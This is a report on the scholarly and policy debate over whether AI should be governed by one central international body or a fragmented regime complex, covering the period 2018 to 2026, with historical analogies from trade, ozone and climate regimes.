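# One International Body or Many: The Debate over Centralised and Fragmented Governance of AI, 2018 to 2026

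## What a central body and a regime complex are

The global governance of artificial intelligence (AI) is the mix of rules, organisations and informal understandings through which governments, international bodies and companies try to steer the technology across national borders. No single organisation is in charge. The United Nations, the G7 group of rich industrial democracies, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy economies) and several technical standards organisations have each issued principles or guidance, little of it binding. Participation is also uneven. A UN advisory body estimated in 2024 that only the seven members of the G7 had joined all seven of the leading initiatives, and that a hundred other states had joined none. The legal scholar Simon Chesterman, who was the body's principal researcher, repeats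 the estimate in *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026).

Since 2018, scholars and officials have argued over whether one international organisation should replace all or part of this arrangement. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) addresses the question using the history of other international institutions and takes its terms from the study of international relations. These terms have narrower meanings than they do in ordinary speech, and scholars do not all use them the same way.

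### Regimes and regime complexes

International relations scholars usually define a regime, following Krasner's *Structural Causes and Regime Consequences* (1982), as the set of principles, norms, rules and decision procedures that states come to expect of one another in one area of their dealings. In world trade, the principles are beliefs about how things work and what is right, such as the belief that open markets make countries richer. The norms are general rights and duties, above all the duty to give every member the same terms as the most favoured one. The rules are specific, such as a ceiling on a given tariff, and the procedures are the accepted ways of making and changing rules, such as rounds of negotiation. A regime often has an organisation with a secretariat and a budget, but it can exist without one because the expectations may be tacit.

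For Krasner, a regime is also more than an agreement, because it needs some sense of obligation that outlasts immediate interests. He borrows an example from the political scientist Robert Jervis. The armies in the Korean War observed certain restraints, such as not bombing each other's sanctuaries, but only while it suited them, and their behaviour changed when interests and power shifted. On this view, the restraints were never a regime because they lacked that sense of obligation. A summit declaration on AI that governments drop once it becomes inconvenient would also fail this demanding test.

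Some scholars doubt that regimes affect what states do. Susan Strange, writing in the same 1982 volume, held that regimes collapse as soon as bargaining power or national interest changes, so that talk of them only hides who has the power. Krasner does not go so far, but he accepts that regimes cannot matter where each state cares only about its lead over the others, and he notes Jervis's observation that there are few regimes in security. Several governments treat AI as a source of military advantage. For military AI, the choice between one institution and many may matter less than whether the leading states want any.

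Krasner and most scholars after him studied regimes one at a time. Kal Raustiala, a law professor, and David Victor, a political scientist, argued in 2004 that this approach no longer fitted a world with so many treaties. In *The Regime Complex for Plant Genetic Resources*, they introduced the term regime complex for "an array of partially overlapping and nonhierarchical institutions governing a particular issue-area".

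Their case was the ownership of seeds, plant extracts and the genes in them. For most of history anybody could take these freely, a practice that lawyers later called the common heritage of mankind. Commercial breeding, and then the genetic engineering of the 1970s, made them valuable, and firms and governments began to claim them. Five sets of international rules and bodies applied to these claims. A 1961 convention on new plant varieties gave breeders a form of intellectual property in them. In 1983 developing countries responded by winning a non-binding declaration at the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) that all plant genetic resources, including bred varieties, were common heritage. A network of crop research centres held a large stock of samples in its gene banks. The 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity recognised each state's sovereignty over its wild plants and called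 on those who profited from them to share the proceeds. Two years later the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property required members to protect new plant varieties through patents or a special system of their own. International law did not rank any of these above the others.

Largely the same governments belonged to the trade organisation and the biodiversity convention, but they sent trade negotiators to the first and environment ministries to the second, while agriculture ministries ran the FAO talks. A single government could therefore favour redistribution in one forum and strict property rights in another. Each side also took its demands to whichever forum suited it, a practice known as forum shopping. Raustiala and Victor found that contradictions rarely lasted inside any one institution and instead collected at what they call the joints between institutions. Diplomats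 spent much of their effort there, writing clauses to keep treaties from interfering with each other or choosing language vague enough for everyone to sign. Either side of the argument over AI can cite this history. By the late 1990s the scattered institutions had converged on property rights without anyone directing them, but it took decades, and a dispute over who should share in the profits was still going on when the article came out.

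Later writers disagreed about the definition. Orsini, Morin and Young, in *Regime Complexes: A Buzz, a Boom, or a Boost for Global Governance?* (2013), required three or more regimes on a common issue, with overlapping membership and interactions that could cause problems. They dropped the absence of hierarchy as a condition because they found it ambiguous and unnecessary. Cihon and colleagues adopted this stricter definition for AI. Alter and Raustiala, in *The Rise of International Regime Complexity* (2018), rejected most of it. For them, it is enough that more than one institution can plausibly claim authority over the same issue, whether or not the institutions interact. But they insist on the absence of hierarchy, meaning that when two institutions' rules conflict, there is no agreed way to decide which prevails. Even the UN Charter's clause giving it precedence over other treaties does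 not resolve such conflicts, because courts and governments contest claims of precedence.

Policy writers tend to use the term "regime complex" more loosely. The Carnegie Endowment's 2024 working paper *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* describes it as a "collage" of overlapping arrangements. For climate change, the paper's list includes UN treaties, the World Bank, a network of cities and a coalition of private financial firms. Many of these would not meet Krasner's definition of a regime.

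Here, a regime complex means several overlapping institutions that govern the same issue, with none ranked above the others. This is close to the 2004 wording, which *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026) treats as the standard way of describing AI governance and *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) repeats almost unchanged. This definition has two advantages over the stricter version. Many AI bodies are too young to show whether they have created lasting expectations, so requiring three full regimes would leave it unclear whether the term applied. Including harmful friction in the definition would also assume that overlap does harm, which the two sides dispute.

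### Centralisation, fragmentation and the choice of words

Centralisation is the degree to which a single global institution governs an issue. A central body is an institution that holds this position, wholly or in part. Cihon and colleagues (2020) placed trade near the centralised end of the range, because the World Trade Organization covers most of it, and the environment well towards the other end. In *The Fragmentation of Global Governance Architectures*, Biermann, Pattberg and colleagues (2009) counted more than 700 multilateral environmental agreements, most of which had developed independently. Neither extreme exists in practice. Biermann, van Driel and colleagues point out in *Governance Fragmentation* that having no fragmentation would mean every treaty and organisation had merged into one, while total fragmentation would mean there were no institutions and therefore no governance.

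Fragmentation is a patchwork of institutions on one issue that differ in scope, membership and often rules. How these institutions fit together matters at least as much as how many there are. By 2009, the ozone layer was covered by a framework convention, the Montreal Protocol of 1987 and four later amendments. Each had its own list of ratifying states, but all belonged to one system, and no significant institution stood outside it. Biermann and colleagues call this synergistic fragmentation. They class climate change as cooperative fragmentation. The United States had stayed out of the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty on emissions, but remained in the convention under which it was adopted, and the institutions did not openly clash. Their example of conflictive fragmentation is plant genetic resources, where major states back different institutions with opposed norms.

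They also warn that the more broadly an issue is defined, the more fragmented its governance will look. AI is especially prone to this. A count of every institution concerned with chatbots, driverless cars, medical software and autonomous weapons would be large, as would a similar count for electricity. A narrower issue, such as the safety testing of the most capable models, involves fewer institutions and might look much less fragmented.

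The terms used in this debate often imply a judgement. Cihon and colleagues note that "decentralisation" sounds like praise to some readers and "fragmentation" like a complaint, though both can describe the same set of institutions. Environmental scholars have also spoken of diversity or a division of labour when they approved, and of treaty congestion when they did not. In writing on AI, Chesterman calls international responses fragmented, unevenly representative and overwhelmingly non-binding. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) describes the same institutions as "networked" and "polycentric", the second a term from Elinor Ostrom's studies of how communities manage water and fisheries without a single authority, and suggests that such an arrangement may suit AI better than any hierarchy. The two largely agree on which institutions exist but differ greatly on whether they will govern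 AI effectively together. This report uses "fragmentation" as a neutral term, as Biermann and colleagues did in 2009.

Keohane and Victor (2010), in *The Regime Complex for Climate Change*, use states' interests to explain why some issues are governed by one institution and others by several. When nearly all the most powerful states want similar things across a broad issue, they demand a single institution, because it makes bargains easier to strike and to monitor, and no viable rival appears. When their interests diverge, major states may prefer several looser institutions to any single one they could realistically get. Keohane and Victor put climate change in the second group and expected it to stay there.

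That is a prediction. They also make an evaluation, that a well-built regime complex adapts better under uncertainty than a comprehensive regime would. Someone could accept the prediction but reject the evaluation, thinking that the world will probably get a patchwork for AI and will be worse off for it. Their evaluation compares the regime complex with any politically feasible comprehensive regime, which is a much lower standard than an ideal one. People in the AI debate can easily forget this and compare the existing patchwork with an agency that works perfectly, or a slow and compromised agency with a patchwork that resolves its own conflicts.

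### What an international body can do

"Governing AI" covers several jobs, and the case for a single body need not be equally strong for each.

One job is to assess the science. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which nearly every state has joined, reviews the research and gives governments a common account of it, but sets no limits on emissions. Some governments have also commissioned their own assessments, as Britain did with the Stern review of the economics of climate change. Keohane and Victor list these without treating them as a threat. Rival reports don't impose conflicting legal duties, but they are a danger if they let each government choose the science it prefers.

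Another task is to set standards. States can agree on one set of rules fairly easily when everyone mainly needs to do the same thing. Alter and Raustiala give air traffic control as an example of a problem simple enough to understand without the idea of a regime complex. Some technical standards for AI, such as a common format for incident reports, may be of this kind. Agreeing on a standard for acceptable risk is harder, because states disagree about what it should be and each would gain from having its own adopted.

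A body can also coordinate national rules, by making laws more alike or by getting regulators to accept one another's tests. This is difficult because laws with similar wording may have different purposes. In a 2024 comparison, the Carnegie Endowment found that the European Union's AI Act aimed to protect fundamental rights, China's binding regulations aimed chiefly to control information, and the United States relied on voluntary commitments that left companies room to innovate. A coordinating body could make the reporting forms compatible without changing those aims.

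Verification and enforcement require the most from states. Verification means checking that states or companies are keeping their promises, as inspectors of the International Atomic Energy Agency do with nuclear material. Enforcement means penalising those that break them. The World Trade Organization could enforce its rules on intellectual property because membership was worth having. According to Raustiala and Victor, many developing countries joined for access to markets and found that they also had to rewrite their patent laws. An AI body with these powers would need a comparable benefit to offer or withhold.

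Other lists divide the functions differently. The Carnegie paper counts sharing AI's benefits with poorer countries as one function and collective security as another. Governance of a single issue can be centralised for one function and fragmented for another, which matters for the choice of design. Climate change, for example, has one dominant scientific panel, which supplies technical information to several other institutions, but no single regulator.

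The scope of a body can vary in the same way. One objection to any central institution is that AI is a collection of unrelated technologies with different risks, which nobody could regulate as one thing. Cihon and colleagues find this only partly convincing, since most countries have an environment ministry even though "environment" is a vague term. They also point out that a central body could cover only part of the field, such as military uses, very advanced systems, or the large stocks of computing hardware those systems depend on. They leave these choices open and assess centralisation in the abstract, using six considerations that range from political power to policy coordination. With the proposals and institutions that have appeared since, it is possible to ask more specifically for which functions, and for which part of AI, one body is better than many.

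## 2018 to 2020: The first proposals and the first attempt to build a body

Some scholars had taken a side in the debate before anyone compared one international body with several. Chidambaram (2017), in *Towards an unanimous international regulatory body for responsible use of Artificial Intelligence*, called for a single international regulator covering every application of AI. Most later proposals were more modest. The one body that governments founded in these years, the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, took two years to launch even though it had no power to regulate.

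### Proposals for a central body

In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2018), the legal scholar Olivia Erdélyi and the computer scientist Judy Goldsmith proposed a new intergovernmental body, the International Artificial Intelligence Organization (IAIO). They reasoned that because AI has effects across borders, anyone subject to several national laws will face conflicting rules. A government that has adopted a policy can also find it hard to withdraw it without political damage. They therefore argued that an international body would do most good if it began work before national laws diverged. The IAIO would bring together officials, companies and academics to discuss AI, and would write standards to guide national lawmakers.

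Erdélyi and Goldsmith used a distinction between hard and soft law, drawn by Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal in 2000, to decide how much power the IAIO should have. Hard law imposes precise, binding duties and lets a third party, such as a court, interpret and enforce them. Soft law is weaker on at least one of these counts. Hard law makes promises more credible, but it restricts states' freedom more and adapts slowly. Violations of AI rules would be hard to detect, and tempting because AI could shift the balance of power between countries. They therefore thought a strong organisation, able to make binding rules, settle disputes and enforce its decisions, would suit the problem better. But governments would be reluctant to hand over decisions that touched on national security, and nobody yet knew exactly which problems the organisation would face. Erdélyi and Goldsmith concluded that the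 IAIO should begin informally and issue only recommendations, guidelines and standards.

Erdélyi and Goldsmith took their models mostly from trade and finance. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade began as a fairly loose arrangement and gradually became the World Trade Organization. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, through which bank regulators coordinate their rules, has stayed informal, and they thought this might explain its success. They left open which of these precedents the IAIO would follow. Their reasons for starting small were uncertainty about AI and governments' reluctance to give up control of military technology. Years of discussion might well reduce the uncertainty, but it is less clear why they would make governments more willing to give up that control.

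In 2019 Kemp, Cihon and five other researchers from Cambridge and Oxford proposed a more ambitious plan, a dedicated AI regime under the UN. They made the proposal in *UN High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation*, a submission to the panel of that name, which the UN Secretary-General had set up the year before with Melinda Gates and Jack Ma as chairs. The regime could be a specialised agency like the World Health Organization, a related organisation like the World Trade Organization, or a subsidiary of the General Assembly like the UN Environment Programme.

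They suggested building it from three components. A coordinator would link the rules that bodies for shipping, road traffic and other fields were already writing, and would prompt new treaties where there were gaps. The Environment Programme had done this for the ozone layer, helping to bring about the 1985 Vienna Convention. An intergovernmental panel would measure and forecast AI's progress and effects, with a full assessment every three years and quicker reports on special issues. A research organisation, funded by governments, would build AI for public purposes such as the UN's development goals. The researchers also wanted other groups with a critical stake in AI to vote alongside governments, as employers' and workers' delegates do at the International Labour Organization.

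Governments can set up a forecasting panel without taking on new duties, but a coordinator achieves little unless other organisations defer to it. The Environment Programme is a doubtful model for a coordinator because, as Cihon and colleagues pointed out in 2020, the bodies that run environmental treaties do not have to defer to it when their work overlaps. Cihon, Maas and Kemp had all signed the submission a year earlier. The UN High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation's *The Age of Digital Interdependence* (2019) set out three possible architectures for digital cooperation in general.

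### Proposals to coordinate existing institutions

In *An Agile Ethical/Legal Model for the International and National Governance of AI* (2018), the ethicist Wendell Wallach and the law professor Gary Marchant doubted that formal regulation could arrive in time, because AI was speeding up while legislatures, regulators and courts were slowing down. Companies, professional societies, universities and governments were producing their own guidelines, mostly in isolation. Wallach and Marchant compared them to an orchestra that needed a conductor and proposed a Governance Coordinating Committee to fill that role. It would keep a public record of significant initiatives, look for gaps and contradictions, warn of problems that nobody was covering, score programmes against their stated goals, and bring the parties together to negotiate. They had first suggested such a committee for the United States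 in 2015, but by 2018 they wanted a global one, with national or regional committees alongside it. The global committee would draw on industry, civil society, governments and standards bodies, and hear from regions that had so far had little say, such as Africa and the Arab world.

The committee would leave existing institutions' authority intact, because they would stay away if they expected to lose it. It would have to rely on others to secure compliance. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission treats a company's failure to keep its public commitments as deception, which it has the power to act against. If a company publicly agreed to a code of practice promoted by the committee and then broke it, the commission could take action. Insurers could make compliance a condition of cover, large buyers could insist on certified products, and courts could use the code to judge whether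 a company had taken due care. But the commission could enforce the code only against companies that had publicly agreed to it, and insurers or buyers could press a developer only if it needed their business.

Wallach and Marchant did not settle who would pay for the committee, hire its staff or judge its work. They suggested starting with a congress, held in a relatively neutral country, to draft guidelines on when companies may use algorithms whose workings nobody can fully explain.

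*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Erdélyi and Goldsmith, 2020), a revision of their earlier paper, described the IAIO and this committee as similar ideas. In the IAIO's early years, both would gather the same kinds of people and rely on guidance without legal force. The IAIO could later take on a growing role in regulation if governments supported it, while a committee that did so would frighten off the institutions it was meant to coordinate. By 2020 Erdélyi and Goldsmith had also become less attached to a new organisation, which they called "not necessarily the best and surely not the only option". Governments might instead give the job to an existing body, and they named the OECD and UNESCO, the UN's educational and scientific agency, among the candidates.

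*Standards for AI Governance* (Cihon, 2019), published in the same year as the UN submission, had already made a detailed case for using the existing bodies that write international technical standards. The main ones working on AI were a joint committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), and the standards arm of the engineers' association IEEE. Their standards are formally voluntary, but other institutions often make them compulsory. World Trade Organization rules require members that regulate a product to use the relevant international standard where it is effective and appropriate. Governments write standards into purchasing contracts. Multinational firms require their suppliers to meet them, and may follow one large market's rules everywhere to limit administrative costs.

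Standards that everyone gains from sharing, such as those for wireless equipment, need little enforcement, but when a standard makes firms pay to protect other people, somebody has to enforce it or reward compliance. Cihon's best example of such a standard is ISO 14001, on environmental management. Certification can cost more than $100,000 per facility, yet there were more than 360,000 certifications across 171 countries in 2017, partly because certification improved firms' reputations with regulators. Cihon conceded that the standard had not solved the larger environmental problems.

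Standards are more limited as a way to govern AI research. The trade rules cover products and their related processes, so they would not cover basic research inside a laboratory. Cihon knew of no precedent for standards on fundamental research, and leading AI laboratories that shared his concerns about risk were absent from the standards committees. He thought a specialised agency might well suit the governance of AI research, and noted that it could adopt any existing standards.

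Existing treaties offered another way to do without a central body. Kunz and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and Robotization*, surveyed the international law on uses of AI and robotics that affect global security. They found much of the regulatory activity in specialist forums. Governments were, for example, updating a road traffic convention to cover driverless cars and discussing autonomous weapons under a convention on conventional arms. Kunz and Ó hÉigeartaigh thought this spread natural because the risks range from discriminatory financial decisions to nuclear war triggered by AI, and many of the forums already shared lessons. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh had also signed the UN submission, which complained that many such initiatives were fragmented in membership and functions. The two views are compatible, since specialist forums may be the right place for most rules and still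 leave out subjects such as AI-enabled surveillance, which the submission wanted a new regime to cover.

In 2020 Jelinek, Kerimi and Wallach proposed a permanent committee of heads of government and leading non-state representatives in *Coordinating Committee for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, a brief for the think tanks that advise the G20 group of large economies. The committee would monitor the risks of AI, give early warnings, consult countries outside the G20 and prepare international agreements. The brief sits between the two sides of the debate. It called direct enforcement through a single legal structure "neither feasible nor desirable", but described the committee as a necessary form of centralisation because governments' demands for control over their own technology were pulling the existing patchwork apart. Jelinek, Kerimi and Wallach expected resistance from large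 powers afraid of losing influence and from businesses that enjoyed informal access to the G20. If governments would not commit the money, the brief suggested starting with a voluntary forum.

### From the International Panel to the Global Partnership

Canada and France had begun work on an institution in 2018. On 7 June, shortly before the G7 summit in Canada, Justin Trudeau and Emmanuel Macron announced a joint statement calling for an international study group on AI. According to Mila's *Signing of the Canada-France Statement on Artificial Intelligence*, the group would consist of experts from government, industry and civil society. In December the two governments announced a mandate for what they now called the International Panel on Artificial Intelligence. The Canadian Prime Minister's office hoped it would become "a global point of reference for understanding and sharing research results",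 and also wanted it to convene other international initiatives.

WIRED's *The World Has a Plan to Rein in AI* reported that the planners modelled the AI panel on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). A French minister expected its members, unlike the IPCC's, to come from the G7 and the European Union, according to Engadget's *Canada and France will explore AI ethics with an international panel* (2018). Kemp and his co-authors welcomed the panel in their UN submission, but they wanted it to eventually become fully intergovernmental and cover weapons. They also warned that its access to expertise and information would need careful design.

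The United States was the more immediate obstacle. After the G7 rejected the plan in 2019, negotiations moved to the OECD. By January 2020 the project had been renamed the Global Partnership on AI, and every G7 member except the United States supported it. France's digital minister, Cédric O, called this "a common consensus but for one country". According to Biometric Update's *U.S. pushes back against international AI regulation efforts*, the White House called the project unnecessary bureaucracy that could hinder AI development, even though its guidance would not be binding.

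The United States changed its mind about joining the Global Partnership on AI on 28 May 2020, when the G7's technology ministers met by video. Some accounts, such as Global Government Forum's *US abandons boycott of global AI partnership* (2020), date the formal launch to that meeting, but the fifteen founding members made their joint announcement on 15 June. They were the G7 countries, the European Union, Australia, India, Mexico, New Zealand, Singapore, Slovenia and South Korea. The OECD hosted the secretariat, and Canada held the first summit online from Montreal that December.

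### Objections to the design and the politics of one state

The American administration objected partly to the panel's design. It had found the original plan "overly focused on regulation", with too little attention to research and development, according to Fox News' *US technology chief warns China twisting AI to target critics*. The panel had no regulatory powers, but its supporters hoped it would build agreement on limiting certain uses of AI, and voluntary guidance can become obligatory, as Cihon's study of standards showed. Michael Kratsios, the White House's chief technology officer, told Fox that years of negotiation had made the administration comfortable with the arrangement.

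The charge of unnecessary bureaucracy could be made against almost any new institution. In May 2019 the United States joined the other OECD members in adopting that organisation's AI principles, yet in the same year it resisted a new body whose guidance would be just as voluntary. This supports the scholars who wanted to work through existing institutions, at least on the question of what governments will agree to.

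Kratsios's other explanation concerned China more than the body's design. In *US Joins International AI Panel*, an Associated Press report carried by Manufacturing Business Technology, he said democracies needed shared principles to counter China's record of "twisting technology" in ways that threatened civil liberties. He also complained that Chinese companies were trying to shape facial recognition standards at the UN. The body's name had already changed while the United States was still refusing to join, so the new name alone did not persuade it. Officials' public statements do not show how much of the decision to join was due to concessions in the text and how much to rivalry with China.

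The rivalry between the United States and China limited what the partnership could become. A scientific panel modelled on the one for climate change needs the main producers of the technology as members, and China was not a founding member. Inviting China would have removed the United States' stated reason for joining. Better drafting could have eased the worry about regulation, but it could not have resolved this conflict.

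The partnership's slow launch is weaker evidence against a central body than it looks. Sceptics can fairly say that if a voluntary group of mostly friendly governments took two years to launch, a regulator with binding powers would take far longer. But six of the G7 members had agreed to proceed, and the one administration holding out reversed itself within months of restating its objections. The partnership also had nothing to enforce, so its history doesn't show whether governments would obey a central body.

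The Global Partnership on AI was a separate body for only a short time. In July 2024, at a meeting in New Delhi, its members and the OECD agreed to combine it with the OECD's own work on AI. The new arrangement kept the partnership's name, was based on the OECD's AI principles and admitted all members of either body on an equal footing, 44 countries in total. Supporters of centralisation can count this as a merger of two overlapping programmes. It also came close to Erdélyi and Goldsmith's 2020 suggestion that an existing organisation might do the job. China remained outside, and the UN later created a scientific panel on AI meant to serve every member state.

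## 2020: The comparison by Cihon, Maas and Kemp

Most early writers on the subject argued for a design of their own, as Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp did when they signed the 2019 call for a UN regime. The next year they used the record of other international institutions to compare one central body with several. They presented *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* at a conference on AI and ethics in New York in February 2020. Governments were still negotiating over what became the Global Partnership on AI, and Cihon and colleagues offered the comparison to officials deciding whether to join, create or forgo such institutions. At the end of 2020 they published a second version, *Fragmentation and the Future*, in the journal *Global Policy*.

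### How the comparison works

Cihon, Maas and Kemp took general claims from the research on fragmentation and regime complexes, illustrated each with historical examples from trade, the environment and other fields, and asked whether AI was likely to follow the same pattern. They arrived at six considerations and judged whether each counted for or against centralisation.

| Consideration | Design favoured | Main historical example | Application to AI |
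|---|---|---|---|
| Political power | One body | Negotiators of environmental treaties avoid trade measures for fear of breaching World Trade Organization (WTO) rules | A strong body could act sooner on forecasts of AI progress |
| Efficiency and participation | One body | Hundreds of environmental treaties are costly to negotiate, carry out and monitor | High costs keep campaign groups away and leave companies' influence unchecked |
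| Slowness and brittleness | Several bodies | A round of trade talks that began in 1986 took 91 months | A central body may arrive too late, or have a mandate that new AI systems outgrow |
| Breadth against depth | Several bodies | Negotiators weakened the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate so that the United States could join | Leading military powers resist limits on military AI |
| Forum shopping | Depends on design | Rich countries moved talks on intellectual property to the WTO | Campaigners may take autonomous weapons to a new forum |
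| Policy coordination | Depends on design | Separate trade treaties merged into the WTO over decades | Existing initiatives coordinate loosely, perhaps too slowly |

The verdicts split evenly, and Cihon, Maas and Kemp did not weight them, so counting them doesn't show whether centralised or fragmented governance is better. The importance of each consideration also depends on what the body does. A panel that only reviews the science needs little power over governments but would benefit a great deal from not competing with other bodies for the same few experts, while a body that penalises rule-breakers needs power above all.

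The journal article keeps the conference paper's verdicts and recommendations but differs in two main ways. First, it lists security regimes beside trade and the environment as a source of lessons, whereas the conference paper used security only for a few examples, such as the treaty banning landmines. Second, it applies the trade-offs to one case, high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The conference paper had mentioned this in a list that included driverless cars and health applications, and had warned that no international law clearly covered it.

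### Political power

Governments that join a regime give up sole control over some rules and some of the knowledge behind them. Cihon, Maas and Kemp reasoned that when only a few institutions hold this authority over rules and knowledge, each has more influence over its members and over rival organisations. Their example is the WTO, whose influence extends beyond trade. Governments writing environmental treaties have left out trade restrictions, or avoided discussing them, because they feared conflict with WTO rules.

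When the WTO opened in 1995, critics warned that its dispute procedure could "chill" environmental regulation, as Deere Birkbeck (2016) records in *20 Years of Debate on Environment, Trade and Sustainable Development*. Cihon, Maas and Kemp took the point from *The Big Chill* (2004), an article by the political scientist Robyn Eckersley. She had explained the mechanism in a conference paper, *The WTO and Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (2003). A WTO member whose exports run into another member's restriction can bring a case, and if it wins it may be able to retaliate against the other country's trade. Few environmental treaties have anything comparable. Of roughly two hundred major ones, about twenty used trade restrictions, some to great effect. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, bars trade in the chemicals it controls with countries that stay outside, which gave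 those countries a strong reason to join. WTO rules do allow exceptions to protect health or conserve natural resources. But a country that relies on an exception has to show that its measure is necessary and restricts trade as little as possible, so treaty negotiators have to consider a future lawsuit as they draft.

Eckersley's best evidence is the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, which lets countries scrutinise and refuse imports of living genetically modified organisms. The talks collapsed in February 1999 because governments could not agree on how the protocol would relate to WTO rules. They agreed on a protocol in 2000, but Eckersley thinks its trade provisions would have been stronger if the WTO had not existed. Nobody can observe what they would have agreed to without the WTO, so the evidence for the chill is indirect. Sceptics pointed out that no government had ever formally challenged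 an environmental treaty at the WTO, and that in 2001 the WTO had accepted a revised American ban on shrimp caught without devices to let turtles escape. Eckersley replied that governments had deliberately kept their right to bring such challenges, which gave negotiators reason to stay cautious.

Eckersley also regards the chill as damage. Cihon, Maas and Kemp treat it as evidence that a central institution has influence, and it is good evidence of that. But the influence came from an organisation with no responsibility for the environment, and in her account it weakened environmental protection. A powerful AI body could do the same to rules on privacy or employment. For some time, though, AI rules are more likely to be the ones weakened, as environmental rules were. A treaty that restricted trade in AI chips or models with non-members would raise the same questions under WTO rules, unless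 governments could justify it on grounds of national security.

Their example of what happens without a central authority concerns hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), chemicals used mainly in refrigerators and air conditioners. The Montreal Protocol had required countries to phase out chemicals that destroy ozone, and industry replaced them with HFCs, which do not. But many HFCs warm the climate hundreds or thousands of times more than the same weight of carbon dioxide. According to du Toit (2023), in *Strengthening the Global Regulation of Hydrofluorocarbons under the Montreal Protocol*, HFC consumption rose from almost nothing in 1990 to the equivalent of more than 1.2 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide by 2010. The Montreal Protocol was therefore adding to the climate change that the UN climate convention was meant to address.

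In 2009 Micronesia and Mauritius proposed adding HFCs to the Montreal Protocol. China, India and other developing countries objected, arguing in part that HFCs belonged under the climate treaties. One of those treaties, the Kyoto Protocol, had meanwhile let factories in developing countries earn carbon credits by destroying an HFC that arises as a by-product, which gave them a reason to produce more of it. Governments agreed to phase down HFCs at a meeting in Kigali on 15 October 2016 (Brack 2016, *A treaty that actually works on climate change*), but the conference paper by Cihon, Maas and Kemp dates the Kigali Amendment to 2015.

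The seven-year delay supports their argument, since the split between two sets of treaties gave reluctant governments a respectable reason to wait. These governments also worried about money, and in 2016 India and the United States announced that they would work for an amendment with more financial support for developing countries. A single environmental organisation would have faced the same dispute over who should pay. The ozone regime was also already among the most unified in environmental politics. The trouble arose where it overlapped with the climate regime, and a central AI body would also overlap with trade, data protection and arms control. Governments solved the HFC problem by amending the ozone treaty, with its secretariat working behind the scenes, and did not found a new organisation.

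Cihon, Maas and Kemp also argued that centralisation could help because nobody knows how AI will develop. A single body with the authority to act on its own forecasts could turn a warning into policy across the whole field. This assumes that governments would let the body act, and they have given the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change no such power.

### Efficiency and participation

Governments often create a central organisation to save money. One secretariat costs less than several doing similar work, and each member has only one set of meetings and reports. Environmental governance lacks these savings because it has hundreds of agreements, some of them overlapping. Officials have to travel to many forums, and separate secretariats repeat each other's work. Lawyers call this treaty congestion, and it burdens both rich and poor countries, though poor countries have fewer officials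 to send.

By 2020 Cihon, Maas and Kemp already saw something similar in AI. Meetings took place at the same time in different parts of the world, and few campaign groups could afford to follow them. Each organisation also had to hire its own machine learning experts, who were scarce and expensive. Cihon, Maas and Kemp worried most that AI companies, which can afford to attend and have knowledge that officials need, would have a better chance of shaping the rules meant to bind them if their critics were absent.

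The argument about cost is sound, but cost is only one of the things that keep countries out. The UN found that a hundred states had joined none of the leading AI initiatives. Congestion may not be the only reason, since Chesterman describes the G7, the G20, the OECD and the Global Partnership as selective groups. More money for travel would not help a country that these groups have not admitted. It needs a body open to every country, and there could be one such body or several.

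A single forum does not guarantee access either, because a dispute on one subject can hold up work on another. When Eckersley wrote in 2003, WTO members had not admitted campaign groups to the organisation's regular work, and any member could veto an intergovernmental organisation's application to observe. The United States and Israel had blocked the Arab League, and states sympathetic to the League then blocked other applicants. As a result, the secretariats of environmental treaties were often unable to attend trade talks that affected them, even though WTO staff could attend the treaties' meetings on request.

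The ozone treaty suggests that funding and votes bring poorer countries in. Only three developing countries, Egypt, Mexico and Uganda, signed the Montreal Protocol at the outset. Its members then set up a fund, paid for by rich countries, to help with the costs of compliance, and gave developing countries half the seats on the committee that manages it. China, India and Brazil joined, and almost every other developing country followed, although the number of institutions had not changed. Du Toit attributes this to the money and the votes.

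### Policy coordination

A central body gives governments one obvious place to settle their differences and makes it less likely that two organisations will receive contradictory instructions. Cihon, Maas and Kemp again cite the WTO, whose members apply common principles, such as equal treatment of trading partners, across almost all trade. They add that its coherence extends into other areas, including the environment. Eckersley's account makes that second claim hard to accept. In 1995 a WTO committee began work on how trade rules should fit with environmental treaties, and eight years later its members were still deadlocked. A minority led by the European Union wanted a clear exemption for the treaties, and most of the others saw no need for one. Although the rules were consistent within the trade system, environmental negotiators had to adjust to trade law and trade negotiators had no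 matching duty.

The opposing view is that separate institutions can coordinate themselves. Secretariats talk to one another, and governments that belong to several organisations can ask each to do its part. Many bodies have tried to cut greenhouse gas emissions within their own remits, often because the members of the climate convention asked them to. Supporters of polycentric governance go further and claim that the results can be better than anything a central planner would produce. They draw on Elinor Ostrom, who argued that initiatives at different levels can take effect without waiting for a global agreement. When one town, country or treaty tries a policy, others can copy it if it works, and the damage stays small if it fails. Some also think such an order has more legitimacy when the major powers want different things.

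Ostrom's argument depends on people being able to see which experiments worked. That is easier with a fishery, where the catch rises or falls, than with a rule meant to prevent a rare and severe accident, which may look successful for years until the accident happens. The argument also depends on mistakes staying local. Mistakes in a facial recognition law mostly would, and countries could learn a good deal from each other's attempts. With high-level machine intelligence, one country's failed experiment might harm everyone, so the case for waiting to see what works is much weaker.

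Cihon, Maas and Kemp doubted that separate institutions would compete and divide up the work of governing AI well. Some scholars compare a regime complex to a market, but markets do badly when a few buyers dominate them. Great powers have that kind of influence over which institutions are used, and the supply of computing power and AI expertise is highly concentrated. Rules on computing power or data would also affect nearly every use of AI, so separate bodies could hardly avoid interfering with each other.

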